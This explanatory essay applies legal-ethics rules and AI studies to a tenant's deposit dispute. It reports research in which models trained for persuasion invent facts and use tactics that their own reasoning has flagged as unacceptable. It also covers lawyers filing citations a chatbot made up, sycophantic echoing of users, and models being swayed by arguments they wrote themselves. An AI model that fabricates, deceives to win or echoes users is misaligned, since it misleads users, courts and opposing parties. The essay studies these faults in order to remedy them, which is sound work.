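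The increase also appeared in tasks the models had not trained on. When they played an estate agent persuading a buyer to view a house, or a nutritionist advising a patient, they invented substantially more facts than before the training.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with the largest shifts in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the strength of each case. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure ranked near the top, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, so honest methods could have earned rewards too. The reward did not depend on how the prosecutor won, so training could strengthen whichever successful methods were easiest for the models.

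Wei and colleagues tested whether models acting as prosecutors could recognise facts they had invented. One example is the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The evidence described a widespread rumour of a phantom, and the statement under test was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The researchers tested such statements in two ways. They either showed a model the case and the evidence and asked whether the statement was true, or returned the model to the middle of its own prosecution speech, where a judge interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer.

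The models accepted more fabrications as true when acting as prosecutor. They also got worse at recognising the same set of fabrications as training went on, even though the ones they produced late in training were easier to spot. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications were deception and others were hallucinations, which the model did not recognise as unsupported.

In the prosecutor's role, the model may instead have stood by a claim it could identify as false because admitting the truth would hurt its case. Either way, whether the model appeared to know that a claim was false depended on when and how the researchers asked. A rule that forbids only known falsehoods would therefore be a poor guide to what an AI may write. Evans and colleagues' standard of negligent falsehood is better because it depends on whether the AI could feasibly have recognised the error.

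Wei and colleagues gave the models instructions that listed acceptable and unacceptable strategies. Before any training for persuasion, these instructions reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. Adding training on 614 clean example games brought the reduction to between 16% and 45%, depending on the model and the source of the examples. Both effects faded once the researchers began rewarding persuasion. In some games, the model used strategies in its speech that its written reasoning had identified as unacceptable.

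Teaching the models to detect fabrications helped even less. They became almost perfect at spotting them but used unacceptable strategies about as often as before, so an AI that can identify an invented fact when asked may still include one in a letter it writes.

Penalties worked better. When the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable strategy a model used in a game, the number of such strategies fell by more than half. The drop was 72% in the smaller model and about 60% in the larger when both had first learned from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. But the penalties reduced pressure tactics more than fabrication and misrepresentation, and they made the models less effective. Without the clean examples, penalised training improved persuasion by only about a quarter.

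The study used small models with an unusually narrow reward, and the juror was also a model, so we can't use it to estimate how often ChatGPT would invent evidence for a tenant. But it does show the kind of incentive developers should avoid. If a company sold demand letters and trained its AI on how much money each letter recovered, the AI would have much the same incentive as the Old Bailey prosecutor, and telling it to be honest would probably not be enough.

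### False citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have put many AI fabrications before judges. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues recount in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). A passenger was suing an airline, and his lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit on his claim. Their brief cited and quoted six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers vouched for them, and in 2023 the judge imposed sanctions for bad faith.

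The tenant's problem is also a missed deadline, and a request for "a case that says the deadline doesn't matter" would be risky for the same reason. If no such case exists, the AI can satisfy the request only by inventing one or misdescribing a real one.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of these incidents. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By October 2026 it held 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Better detection may account for some of the growth, but eDiscovery Today points out that it should also have turned up more cases from earlier years.

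With some exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Its total leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and it can't show how common errors are because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI.

In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or about 42%, someone cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. This is harder to catch than an invented case, which a lawyer can usually expose by searching a legal database.

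Demir tested how models behave when the right authority is missing. Each of 5,314 multiple-choice questions showed a passage from a court opinion that cited a case, and asked what that case had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct answer with a similar ruling from another case and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models picked one of the wrong rulings in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly cheap models, set to do little or no reasoning, and stronger ones may do better. But they hadn't been asked to argue a side, which would presumably make them even more likely to choose a case that almost fits. Demir also cites research in which most models produced a legal argument even though they had been told to stop if the facts gave no basis for one.

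Checking answers with a second model can reduce wrong citations. Demir tried "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them chose a wrong ruling in 30% of the altered questions, but it also rejected the correct ruling in 26% of the questions that had one. Demir halved the best text-generating model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed.

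Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested how well models catch wrong citations. He took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, and either swapped the case for an unrelated one or kept the case and changed only the page number. He gave 14 model configurations the passage and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the right subject, even if it didn't support the claim. When told to check the cited page closely, they caught more errors but also rejected more good citations.

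The newest models in Verma's study included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the latest. Even so, an AI may have opened a source without checking it. When it cites a statute in the tenant's letter, it should also show the tenant the sentence it relies on, so the tenant can compare that sentence with the letter.

### From knowing to checking

False citations have exposed a gap in lawyers' honesty rules, because a lawyer who never checked a citation can say they did not know it was false. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a lawyer who unknowingly files an invented case has mainly failed in competence and diligence. They say it becomes a breach of candor when the lawyer learns, or has strong reason to suspect, that the case is false and still relies on it. California already forbids lawyers to knowingly misquote an authority or cite an overruled decision, according to LawSites'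 *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026).

The State Bar of California has proposed closing this gap. In the version it released for public feedback in June 2026, a new comment to Rule 3.3 would make checking part of the duty of candor. Before submitting anything to a tribunal, a lawyer would have to verify that each cited authority exists and is accurate, and ensure that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The State Bar left this wording unchanged after the first round of public comments. It has not yet adopted the amendments, and its *Public Comment* page lists them as open for comment again until January 12, 2027.

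A companion proposal may matter more for chatbots, because most of what they write for people in disputes never goes to a court. A new comment to Rule 1.1, on competence, would also require lawyers to verify that any law they cite to a client or another party exists and is accurate. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) bases this requirement on a lawyer's duty to use only means "consistent with the truth". The comment would cover both the tenant's letter and the advice if a lawyer had written them.

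California has also passed a law on this, Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026). It requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify what an AI produces and to correct its errors. No paper filed in court may contain a citation that a lawyer responsible for it "has not personally read and verified", according to the final wording quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, thinks this applies even when the citation came from a colleague or an old brief.

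In the ABA Journal's *Best Judgment*, Memphis lawyer Pera says ethics specialists generally agree that the existing rules are enough. The sanctions in *Mata* support that view, because the judge imposed them without any rule about AI. But the *Mata* lawyers had made things worse by defending the false cases. A duty to check would also apply to a lawyer who made an honest mistake and admitted it at once.

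A duty to check would suit an AI better than a ban on known falsehoods, because nobody would have to establish what the AI believed. An AI with web access can open a statute before citing it. If it can't open the statute, it can tell the user that it hasn't checked the citation, or leave the citation out. Many demand letters don't need a citation. A tenant who writes "I ask you to return the $400 you kept for cleaning" has made a clear request without any case law.

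California's proposed comment on citations covers fabrication and misstatement but adds nothing on omission. A lawyer could verify every citation in a brief and still leave out the decision that matters most. The existing duty to disclose adverse authority would apply only if the lawyer knew of that decision.

### Measuring what a text leaves out

Fact-checking is a poor way to find omissions because it starts from what the writer included. Both persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues rated the claims that models made. Leaving out evidence is not among the 11 unacceptable strategies that Wei and colleagues listed. A prosecutor in their games could have ignored all the evidence that favoured the defendant and still counted as fully honest, unless the model checking its speeches classed this as misrepresentation. So the fall in unacceptable strategies under penalties doesn't show that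 the speeches became more balanced.

Relying on an AI to check its finished letter for omissions is also risky, because the model in Song's study missed most of the omissions planted in the documents it reviewed.

Taranukhin and Shwartz offer a way to score omissions in legal answers. Evaluators would record the authorities a system left out as well as those it cited, and would judge whether it should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for more facts or given a warning. The researchers tried the method on 18 short answers they had written themselves. Every answer of the "default rule" type cited a real source on the right subject, but in many of them the source did not support the advice. The researchers designed the answers to fail in this way, so the exercise shows that the method can detect the problem but not how often AI systems have it.

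The Old Bailey records would allow a more direct test. Researchers could mark each item of evidence as helping or hurting the prosecution, ask a model for a prosecution speech, and compare the balance of evidence in the speech with that in the record. Lind and colleagues made the same comparison for law students in their experiment. The researchers could then ask the model, in the same conversation, whether the prosecution is likely to succeed, and count how many of the items that hurt the prosecution appear in its answer. Omissions from the speech and from the answer would need separate scores, because leaving those items out may be acceptable in advocacy but would make the advice bad.

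### What a requested argument may leave out

The rules and evidence so far suggest a test. An AI may leave a point out of a requested argument if all of these conditions hold:

1. Every sentence in the text is still true, and still gives a fair impression of what it describes, for a reader who doesn't know the point.
2. The AI has told the user about the point, if it could change what the user does.
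3. The people who will act on the text already know the point or have a fair chance to discover it first.
4. The point is not controlling law that directly opposes the user's side, in a text addressed to a court that hasn't heard about that law from anyone else.

Taranukhin and Shwartz provide a test for applying the second condition. They call a legal claim consequential if whether it is true would plausibly change a user's legal action, deadline, assessment of risk or need for professional help. The same test works for omissions.

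The test covers only what a writer may leave out. Inventing or misstating facts is never acceptable in a factual letter, however partisan the user wants it to be.

The AI may leave the burn mark out of the letter to the landlord, who already knows about it, as long as the letter doesn't claim that the kitchen was in perfect condition. The AI must still tell the tenant that the photograph supports the landlord, because this could affect the tenant's decision whether to accept an offer.

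The answer changes if the tenant wants to post the letter online to warn other renters, who haven't seen the worktop and can't easily find out about it. A post that accused the landlord of inventing the damage would fail the first condition, and one that only complained about the $800 charge would probably fail the third. The AI could write about the cleaning charge alone, or mention that the two sides disagree about a burn.

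**The missed deadline.** Before the tenant sends anything, the AI must explain the seven-day rule and the date the tenant mailed the objection, because both could change what the tenant does.

The landlord received the late objection and can work out the date, but he may not know the rule. If he doesn't, he might return $800 that he could have kept. This is the hardest case for the test, but I would still allow the omission, because a landlord has a fair chance to look up the law on deposits before he pays, and because a letter that only asks for the money doesn't imply that the tenant objected in time. Lawyers' rules would allow it too. Someone who wanted one strict standard of honesty for every reader could reasonably disagree, particularly if the landlord were elderly and letting a spare room.

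In the reversed case, the landlord's letter about the missed deadline fails the test because it encourages the tenant to give up the $400 for cleaning as well. The landlord would have to add that the deadline affects only the charge for damage, or leave the deadline out.

If the dispute reaches court, the AI should cite the seven-day rule in the tenant's filing unless the landlord already has. No professional rule requires this of an AI helping a tenant who has no lawyer, but the judge needs to know the law just as much. The filing may leave the mailing date for the landlord to prove, as a lawyer's filing could, but it must not say or imply that the objection was on time. If the judge asks the tenant for the date, the AI should not help the tenant avoid the question.

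## Whether arguing a side changes the advice that follows

An AI that leaves the burn mark and the late objection out of the tenant's letter still has to be frank with the tenant about them. It can do this only if writing the letter hasn't changed its estimate of the case. Legal ethics relies on lawyers being able to argue for $1,200 while privately expecting $400. A language model may be worse at this, because it bases its advice partly on the argument it has just written.

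### How a letter can affect the next answer

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the text before it. In a chat, that text normally includes the user's messages, any uploaded files and the model's own earlier replies. When the tenant asks "Should I sue?", the model continues a conversation that already contains several paragraphs in the tenant's favour. It has no separate record of what it would have said before it wrote the letter.

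Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, express the effect as a change in probabilities. In plain words, their notation describes a shift from

p(answer | question) to p(answer | question, earlier text),

where the vertical bar means "given".

Some of this shift is desirable. Without the earlier text, the AI would know nothing about the photograph or the date on which the tenant mailed the objection. It helps to split the earlier text into the facts and the letter, and to compare

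p(answer | question, facts) with p(answer | question, facts, letter).

The letter only rearranges facts the AI already had, so the AI's advice should be nearly the same whether or not it drafted the letter first. The advice might differ a little for a good reason, for instance if drafting the letter brought up a point of law that the AI would otherwise have missed. Any other difference is harmful carry-over. A test that starts a new conversation for every question, as Pradhan and colleagues' study of AI advice does, cannot detect this carry-over.

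### Essays for and against Putin

The best-known test of whether arguing a side on request affects what a model says afterwards dates from October 2024. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) borrowed a method from psychology. People who agree to write an essay for a position they oppose often move toward that position afterwards, and the study tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would do the same.

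The first study had 150 conversations. In 50 of them GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words in favour of Vladimir Putin, in 50 it wrote one against him, and in 50 it wrote about the normal distribution, the bell curve used in statistics. In the prompt for the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose which side to argue, but that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other.

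The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told the model, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task". They asked it to rate Putin from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so one rating could not influence another. They then combined the four ratings into a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

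The mean score was 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after a control essay on the normal distribution and −1.03 after a hostile essay. The researchers measured effect size with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' means divided by the typical spread within the groups. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. Compared with the control essay, d was 2.16 for the favourable essay and 1.80 for the hostile one.

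The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half the prompts offered a choice, as before. The other half gave an order, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

| Essay | Mean score, ordered | Effect size (d), ordered | Mean score, offered a choice | Effect size (d), offered a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | – | 0.01 | – |
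| Against Putin | −0.91 | 1.37 | −1.08 | 1.83 |

Ratings moved in the direction of the essay in both halves, and moved further when the model had apparently chosen. Choice had a large effect for favourable essays (d = 0.98) and a small one for hostile essays (d = 0.25). The researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays to check whether GPT-4o had simply written better ones when offered a choice. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

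The effect sizes sound more dramatic than the opinions do. A model that gets the same prompt repeatedly tends to give similar answers, so the spread within each group is small and d comes out large. The raw ratings from an earlier pilot study are easier to interpret. When the researchers ordered the essays, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 5.2 on average after a favourable essay, 4.0 after a control essay and 2.9 after a hostile one. That is roughly the distance from "slightly good" to "slightly bad", which would matter a great deal in advice. In another pilot, on whether Putin was visionary, the averages were 5.9, 5.8 and 5.3. (The pilots did not tell the model to disregard the essay.)

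The main studies also covered only one model, GPT-4o, and one man. Repeating a question hundreds of times gives a precise average for that question but does not show how far the model's answers would have shifted on a question about deposits.

A tenant who asks for a letter is closer to the researchers who gave orders than to those who offered a choice. So the important result for requested arguments is that ratings moved a long way even when the model had no apparent choice and was told to set the essay aside, though this is the less surprising result.

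### Is it dissonance or just context?

People's attitudes change more after they write an essay if they believe they chose to write it. One common explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. Because choice also affected GPT-4o, Lehr and colleagues made the bolder suggestion that it had developed a functional analogue of a human self, though they said this did not mean it was conscious.

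They considered a simpler explanation called a context window effect. The context window is the text a model can take into account, and favourable text in it may make later text more favourable. They accepted that this might explain the first study and the shifts after essays the model was ordered to write, but argued that it could not explain why choice mattered. Lehr made the same argument in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), where he agreed that it "does make sense" for positive text about Putin to lead to more of it.

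Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that the context window is not a rival explanation, because everything a model writes depends on it. Small changes in a prompt's wording or format can have large effects on a model's output, and explaining them doesn't require supposing that the model has a self. The researchers also repeated the first study three times with one change: the model wrote the essay in some conversations, and the user's message supplied it in others. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases. This happened in the ordinary chat interface, through the developers' programming interface, and when the researchers put the whole exchange in a single message.

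In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues rejected the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as a person. They maintained that it mimics human dissonance, and presented new data that they said invalidated their critics' evidence.

Cummins and colleagues' experiments give good reason to think that a model can be influenced by an essay it didn't write. But they varied who wrote the essay, not whether the model had a choice, so they did not test the finding Lehr and colleagues relied on most. That finding also has a weakness, because the two kinds of prompt differed in more than choice. One included an explanation that the researchers needed more essays of a certain kind, while the other included the phrases "you must" and "I insist". GPT-4o may have been responding to any of that wording.

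A tenant who wants advice can ignore most of this dispute. If the AI says the claim is worth $1,200 when it is worth $400, the tenant may turn down a fair offer, whether the cause is something like dissonance or just the presence of the letter. The cause matters more to someone designing a remedy. If a model's own arguments influence it more than other people's, presenting the letter as another person's work should help. If any one-sided text has the same effect, the designer has to keep the letter out of the model's input.

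### Newer models

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since releasing it in 2024, so the Putin experiment is now mainly of historical interest. No published study appears to have repeated it on a 2026 model.

The nearest thing to a repeat is Wang and Koch's *Beyond Sycophancy* (July 2026). They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then presented each dilemma again with a line that falsely gave the model's previous answer as a number it had not preferred. They counted the model as having adopted the false answer if it now gave that number a higher probability than its original answer.

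GPT-4o adopted the false answer in 90% of cases, compared with 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for GPT-5.4. The answer's supposed source also affected the newer models much less. GPT-4o adopted 91% of the answers that Wang and Koch presented as its own, 44% of those presented as the user's and 17% of those presented as another AI's. For GPT-5.4, the adoption rates for answers presented as its own and as another AI's differed by only five percentage points.

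These results suggest that the Putin effect would be smaller today. But a demand letter contains several paragraphs of reasons, while a line stating a previous answer contains none. In another part of the study, Wang and Koch reminded each model of its real answer and then gave it an argument for a different one. All eight models moved toward the position argued for, covering 30% to 50% of the distance when it was one or two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away.

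If legal advice follows the same pattern, the letter is unlikely to convince an AI that a $400 claim is worth $1,200, but it might push the estimate to $550, a mistake the tenant would find much harder to recognise. However, that pattern comes from moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers. When Wang and Koch tested four of the models on 17 factual questions, the effect of distance mostly disappeared, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move toward the wrong answer at all. The tenant's question involves both facts, such as Michigan's seven-day deadline, and judgment, such as whether $400 justifies a day in court.

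### Debating, being persuaded and reading

Geng and colleagues studied longer and more varied conversations. They asked models a question, had them complete a task, and asked the same question again. In the debate task, two models from different companies took opposing sides and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind. Both tasks used moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. In a reading task, which used political questions, models read texts of up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures. In a research task, the model searched the web for its own material about such figures.

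The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

Grok 4, which was tested only on reading and research, changed 27.2% of its answers after reading. The models' actions changed too. When Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position, GPT-5 chose a different action in 40.6% of cases after a debate.

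The debate column can't show that arguing a side changes a model's later opinion, because each model also had to read its opponent's arguments. The researchers chose topics on which the two models disagreed at the start, so a model that defended its original view and then abandoned it would have been persuaded by its opponent, despite its own arguments. The worry in the tenant's case is the opposite, that an AI with no opponent might come to believe its own letter.

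The persuasion and reading results concern text that came from someone else, but they are still relevant to how quickly carry-over might set in. In the persuasion results, most of the change in stated answers came in the early rounds, so a single letter might be enough to change some answers. Actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

Reading whole documents changed stated answers more than doing research did. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents tend to store short excerpts and summaries instead of complete texts. To find out which sentences were responsible for the changes from reading, they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, on a small set of topics. The answers often changed about as much as they had with the full text. This suggests that the general slant of a long text can matter as well as its specific claims. If so,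 deleting the worst sentences from a letter might not remove its influence.

### Text the model was given

Other studies measure how one-sided text affects a model that has read it but did not write it. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote questions on 30 disputed historical, political and religious topics and put three to seven short arguments for one side into the prompt. He asked five models each question 50 times and recorded the most common response.

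Giving the models the arguments never lowered their agreement with the viewpoint and usually raised it. When asked directly, Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 3% of topics without the arguments and on 47% after reading them as a paragraph. Even so, across all the models and settings, most opinions stayed negative or neutral. Agreement dropped when Cisneros-Velarde swapped in arguments from a different question, so the content of the arguments mattered. His arguments were single sentences and his models mostly small, which may be why specific content mattered more than in Geng and colleagues' long readings.

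One of his comparisons resembles the difference between reading an argument and making it. Some prompts presented the arguments as a plain block of text, while others told the model that it had already agreed with each argument in turn. When the question asked whether the model itself agreed, the supposed history of agreement shifted more opinions in seven of ten comparisons. When the question called for "yes" or "no", the plain block did at least as well for most models. So a tenant who asks "Do you think I should sue?" might get a different answer from one who asks "Is this claim worth pursuing?"

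*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) used human-written arguments on 107 issues disputed in the United States. All nine models tested changed their positions on many issues, but some views were firm. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time when it had seen no arguments. Every model tested on the full set of issues had some on which even one-sided arguments did not change its position. On a few issues, one-sided arguments moved a model slightly toward the opposite side.

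None of these models had been asked to write the arguments. A model that writes a letter has to choose the helpful facts and word each point, which could influence it more than reading does, or could make the weak points more obvious. Cummins and colleagues compared text the model wrote with text it was given, but only with GPT-4o and only on Putin. Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey prosecutors accepted more fabrications as true when a judge questioned them in the middle of a speech, but they were still playing their role, whereas the tenant's AI should have left its role by the time it gives advice.

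### An experiment on requested arguments

Researchers could isolate the effect of asking a model to argue a side by giving it the facts of a dispute, varying only the next request, and then asking the same question about the likely outcome.

| What comes between the facts and the question | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows the model's estimate from the facts alone |
| A neutral summary by the model | Controls for writing at length about the case |
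| A letter by the model for the tenant | Tests the effect of arguing one side |
| A letter by the model for the landlord | Tests whether the effect reverses with the side |
| The tenant's letter, pasted in as someone else's work | Separates writing an argument from reading it |
| The request for the tenant's letter, with the letter deleted | Separates the letter from the user's apparent wishes |

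The main result would be a simple difference:

carry-over = average estimate after the tenant's letter − average estimate after the neutral summary.

If a model valued the claim at $400 after the summary and $550 after the letter, the carry-over would be $150.

The neutral summary is necessary because conversations can drift even when nobody takes a side. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model discuss controversial topics with each other. Over many turns, each model's replies settled into a pattern characteristic of that model, whether the copies had opposing sides or were neutral.

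Deleting the letter addresses a different problem. Someone who asks for a letter on the tenant's behalf probably wants the tenant to win, and a model may adjust its advice to please them. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard the essay partly because they worried about this too. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar control to study how models respond when users push back. It replays a conversation with one line changed and compares the result with a version without that line. To avoid the same problem, the person asking in the experiment should have no stake in the dispute, as with a law teacher preparing a class.

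The researchers should use many disputes instead of repeating one, and should choose cases that a court has already decided but the model is unlikely to have seen. They could then measure whether the advice became less accurate as well as whether it changed, since a letter that led the model to identify a real legal point would improve the estimate. They should also ask for the estimate in several forms, such as a sum of money, a yes or no, and ordinary written advice, because Cisneros-Velarde's results varied with the form of the question. In the written advice, they could count how often the model mentions the burn mark and the late objection, since it could keep its estimate at $400 but stop telling the tenant why.

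### Possible remedies

It is easy to tell the AI to ignore the letter, but Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o such an instruction and its ratings still moved. They did not run the main studies without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat. Newer models may also follow it better, but developers would need to test it before relying on it.

The most direct remedy is a new conversation that contains the facts but not the letter, but it may not work for two reasons. Some chatbots carry information between conversations through a memory feature, which Lehr and colleagues switched off for their main studies. The tenant may also paste the letter into the new chat, and Cummins and colleagues found that supplied text also influenced GPT-4o.

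Their result also counts against giving the letter to a separate advisor to assess, though how the advisor receives it may matter. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models gave way to a user's rebuttal more often when it came up in conversation than when they compared the two positions as a neutral judge. An advisor could therefore estimate the claim from the facts before reading the letter as a document to criticise.

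If a system deletes the letter but keeps the tenant's messages, it also keeps the request for the letter, so any bias that comes from trying to please the tenant would remain. The system could also replace "Write the strongest letter you can to get my money back" with a neutral note that the user asked for a draft.

The AI could write the landlord's best reply before it advises the tenant, so that the conversation contains both sides' arguments. But the order of the two letters could affect the advice. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated a suspect's guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. If the tenant's letter came second, the advice might still lean toward the tenant. A system could ask for the advice twice, with the letters in opposite orders, and tell the tenant if the answers differed.

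A more serious problem is that two equally forceful letters can make an unequal case look balanced. An AI that split the difference between the letters would overvalue the tenant's worktop claim and undervalue the cleaning claim. The opposing advocates in Lind and colleagues' experiment also made weak cases look stronger.

**Giving the assessment first.** If the AI estimates the claim before it writes the letter, like an arbitrator with a sealed decision, writing the letter can't affect the estimate. This doesn't require a new conversation or a second model, so it looks like the best default for a chatbot. It doesn't correct any bias that comes from hearing only the tenant's story.

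The early estimate would also influence later answers. This helps while the facts stay the same, since the model can weigh the estimate against the letter, but it could be a drawback if the facts change. When Wang and Koch's models had adopted a false previous answer, most of them kept it in a quarter to a half of cases, even after reading an argument for their original view. A tenant who finds new evidence should therefore start a new conversation, give the AI all the facts again and ask for a new estimate.

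## Whether the advice is candid and whose opinion it carries

An AI that estimates the tenant's claim before writing the letter avoids carry-over, but its estimate may still be bad advice. The AI might tell the tenant what they hope to hear, or it might prefer one outcome, such as settling quietly, and choose its points to favor it. In both cases the tenant would believe they had received a frank opinion.

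### Three parts of frank advice

Michels (2010), in *Lawyer Independence*, separates Rule 2.1's standard for advisors into three demands: independence, professional judgment and candor.

Independence here means independence from the client. Michels quotes a legal treatise's warning that a lawyer who wants to keep a client may "play sycophant". The pressure is partly financial, but lawyers also look for a way to say yes because they see themselves as helpers.

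Professional judgment limits how far a lawyer's own preferences can shape the advice. The lawyer must first learn enough about the facts and the law, and on Michels's reading may not give the advice if the client withholds necessary information. The lawyer must then interpret the law by standards that other lawyers accept, not offer a personal "take", though two lawyers who follow those standards can still disagree.

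Candor means passing on the conclusion accurately. Michels adds that the lawyer should explain the reasoning and say so when the law could legitimately support a contrary reading.

Michels thinks the rule on independence exists mainly to protect other people from a client's crime or fraud, and that separate duties of competence and communication protect the client. Nobody in the deposit dispute is planning a fraud, so his theory doesn't directly cover the tenant's question. His three demands are still a useful checklist for an AI, because it can fail to meet each one separately. An AI that lacks independence shifts its answers toward what the user already thinks. An AI that puts its own preferences ahead of professional judgment steers the user toward those preferences. An AI that does either without saying so also fails to be candid.

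### Measuring steering and echoing together

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured both failures in six models. They wrote or adapted 220 questions that they considered to have no correct answer, each with two opposing one-sentence answers. There were 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. One question is whether governments should cancel student debt, and another is whether it is acceptable to ask friends how much rent they pay.

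The researchers put each question to each model in four ways, always in a new conversation:

- **Forced choice.** The model had to pick one of the two answers. Its usual pick over six attempts counted as its own side.
- **Advocacy.** The user asked for the strongest good-faith argument for one answer.
- **Hypothetical.** The user had been asked the question, leaned toward one answer and wanted help thinking it through.
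- **Advice.** The user faced the decision personally, leaned toward one answer and wanted the same help.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which answer it supported and how strongly. The researchers then set the signs so that a positive score always favoured the model's own side. This gives two scores for each question. Call the score *a* when the user asks for or leans toward the model's side, and *b* when the user asks for or leans toward the other side. Then

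m = (a + b) / 2 and d = (a − b) / 2.

The average, m, measures the pull toward the model's own side. Half the difference, d, measures the pull toward the user's.

Suppose a model's own side is that an employee should report a colleague's mistake. A user who leans toward reporting gets a reply scored +3, and a user who leans against it gets a reply scored +1. Then m = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and d = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. Both replies argue for reporting, but the user who already agrees gets the stronger argument.

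A model that only echoes the user would score +4 and −4, so m = 0 and d = 4. A model that gives its own side to everyone would score +4 both times, so m = 4 and d = 0. A model that backs neither side would have m = 0 and d = 0.

### Good advocates, different advisors

In advocacy, all six models argued for whichever side the user named. Across all questions, d averaged 3.87, close to the maximum of 4, and m was near zero.

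The models behaved very differently once the user wanted help thinking. The table shows their replies to the hypothetical versions of the public-policy questions.

| Model | Pull toward its own side (m) | Pull toward the user's side (d) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
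| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly echoed the user. Grok sometimes did too, but on student debt it opened every reply with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse usually declined to reach a verdict, apparently because Muse was withholding its positions and Sonnet mostly had no strong ones. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%.

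When the decision was the user's own, the models became less willing to follow the user (d fell by about half a point on average) but did not push their own side any harder (m stayed roughly the same). The subject made more difference. Every model pushed its own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy, so a check for political bias alone would miss most of the steering.

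The results come from single replies to one English prompt per type of request, with the models' reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The users always stated a leaning, so the study can't show how the models would answer a tenant who asks "Should I sue?" without stating one.

### When a firm view is good advice

A high m is not always a fault. An AI shows the independence Michels wants from a lawyer if it tells every tenant in this position that the claim is worth about $400, whether the tenant hopes for $1,200 or is ready to give up. That AI will score high on m and near zero on d.

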